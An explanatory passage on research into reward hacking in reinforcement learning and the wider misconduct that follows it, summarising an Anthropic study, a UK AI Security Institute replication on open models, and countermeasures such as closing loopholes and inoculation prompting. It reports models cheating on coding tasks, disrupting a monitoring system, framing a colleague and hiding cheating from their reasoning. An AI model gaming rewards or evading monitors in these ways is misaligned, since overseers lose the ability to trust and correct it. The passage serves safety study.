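Reinforcement learning threatens safety training more directly when the agent can earn reward by cheating. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat in its own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

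The experiment used programming tasks with three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic documents. The models were then tested for misconduct such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague.

When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat under most of the KL coefficients tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). Wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the four worst runs, its average rate across the tests was between 4 and 6 percent. A KL penalty made no visible difference for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, whose misconduct rate was 4.0 percent without a penalty and 4.3 percent at 0.02. With a coefficient of 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter model more often cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning,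 which would make the cheating harder to monitor.

Learning from documents produced more misconduct in the smaller Olmo model. Its two runs had average misconduct rates of 12.8 and 10.0 percent, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65 and 39 percent of trials. The GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from documents.

The most direct countermeasure is to close the loopholes. When Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the loopholes disabled, misconduct was clearly lower for the larger Olmo model. The difference was less certain for the smaller model, because its behaviour also worsened slightly without any cheating.

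Another countermeasure, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that using the loopholes is acceptable, so that it does not learn to see itself as breaking the rules. Anthropic found that this limited wider misconduct. In the replication, the average rate of misconduct was highest when the prompt included a request to cheat, but Golechha and colleagues say the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

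Safety training can also cover more of the situations an agent will face. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that when it trained Claude 4, nearly all its reinforcement-learning environments for harmlessness were conversations without tools. It has since added tools to these environments. It also trained models on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories of AI systems behaving well. This training improved the models' behaviour, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

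Finding the remaining problems before release is still difficult. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier audits had not found misconduct that severe. It has since added direct tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted scope.
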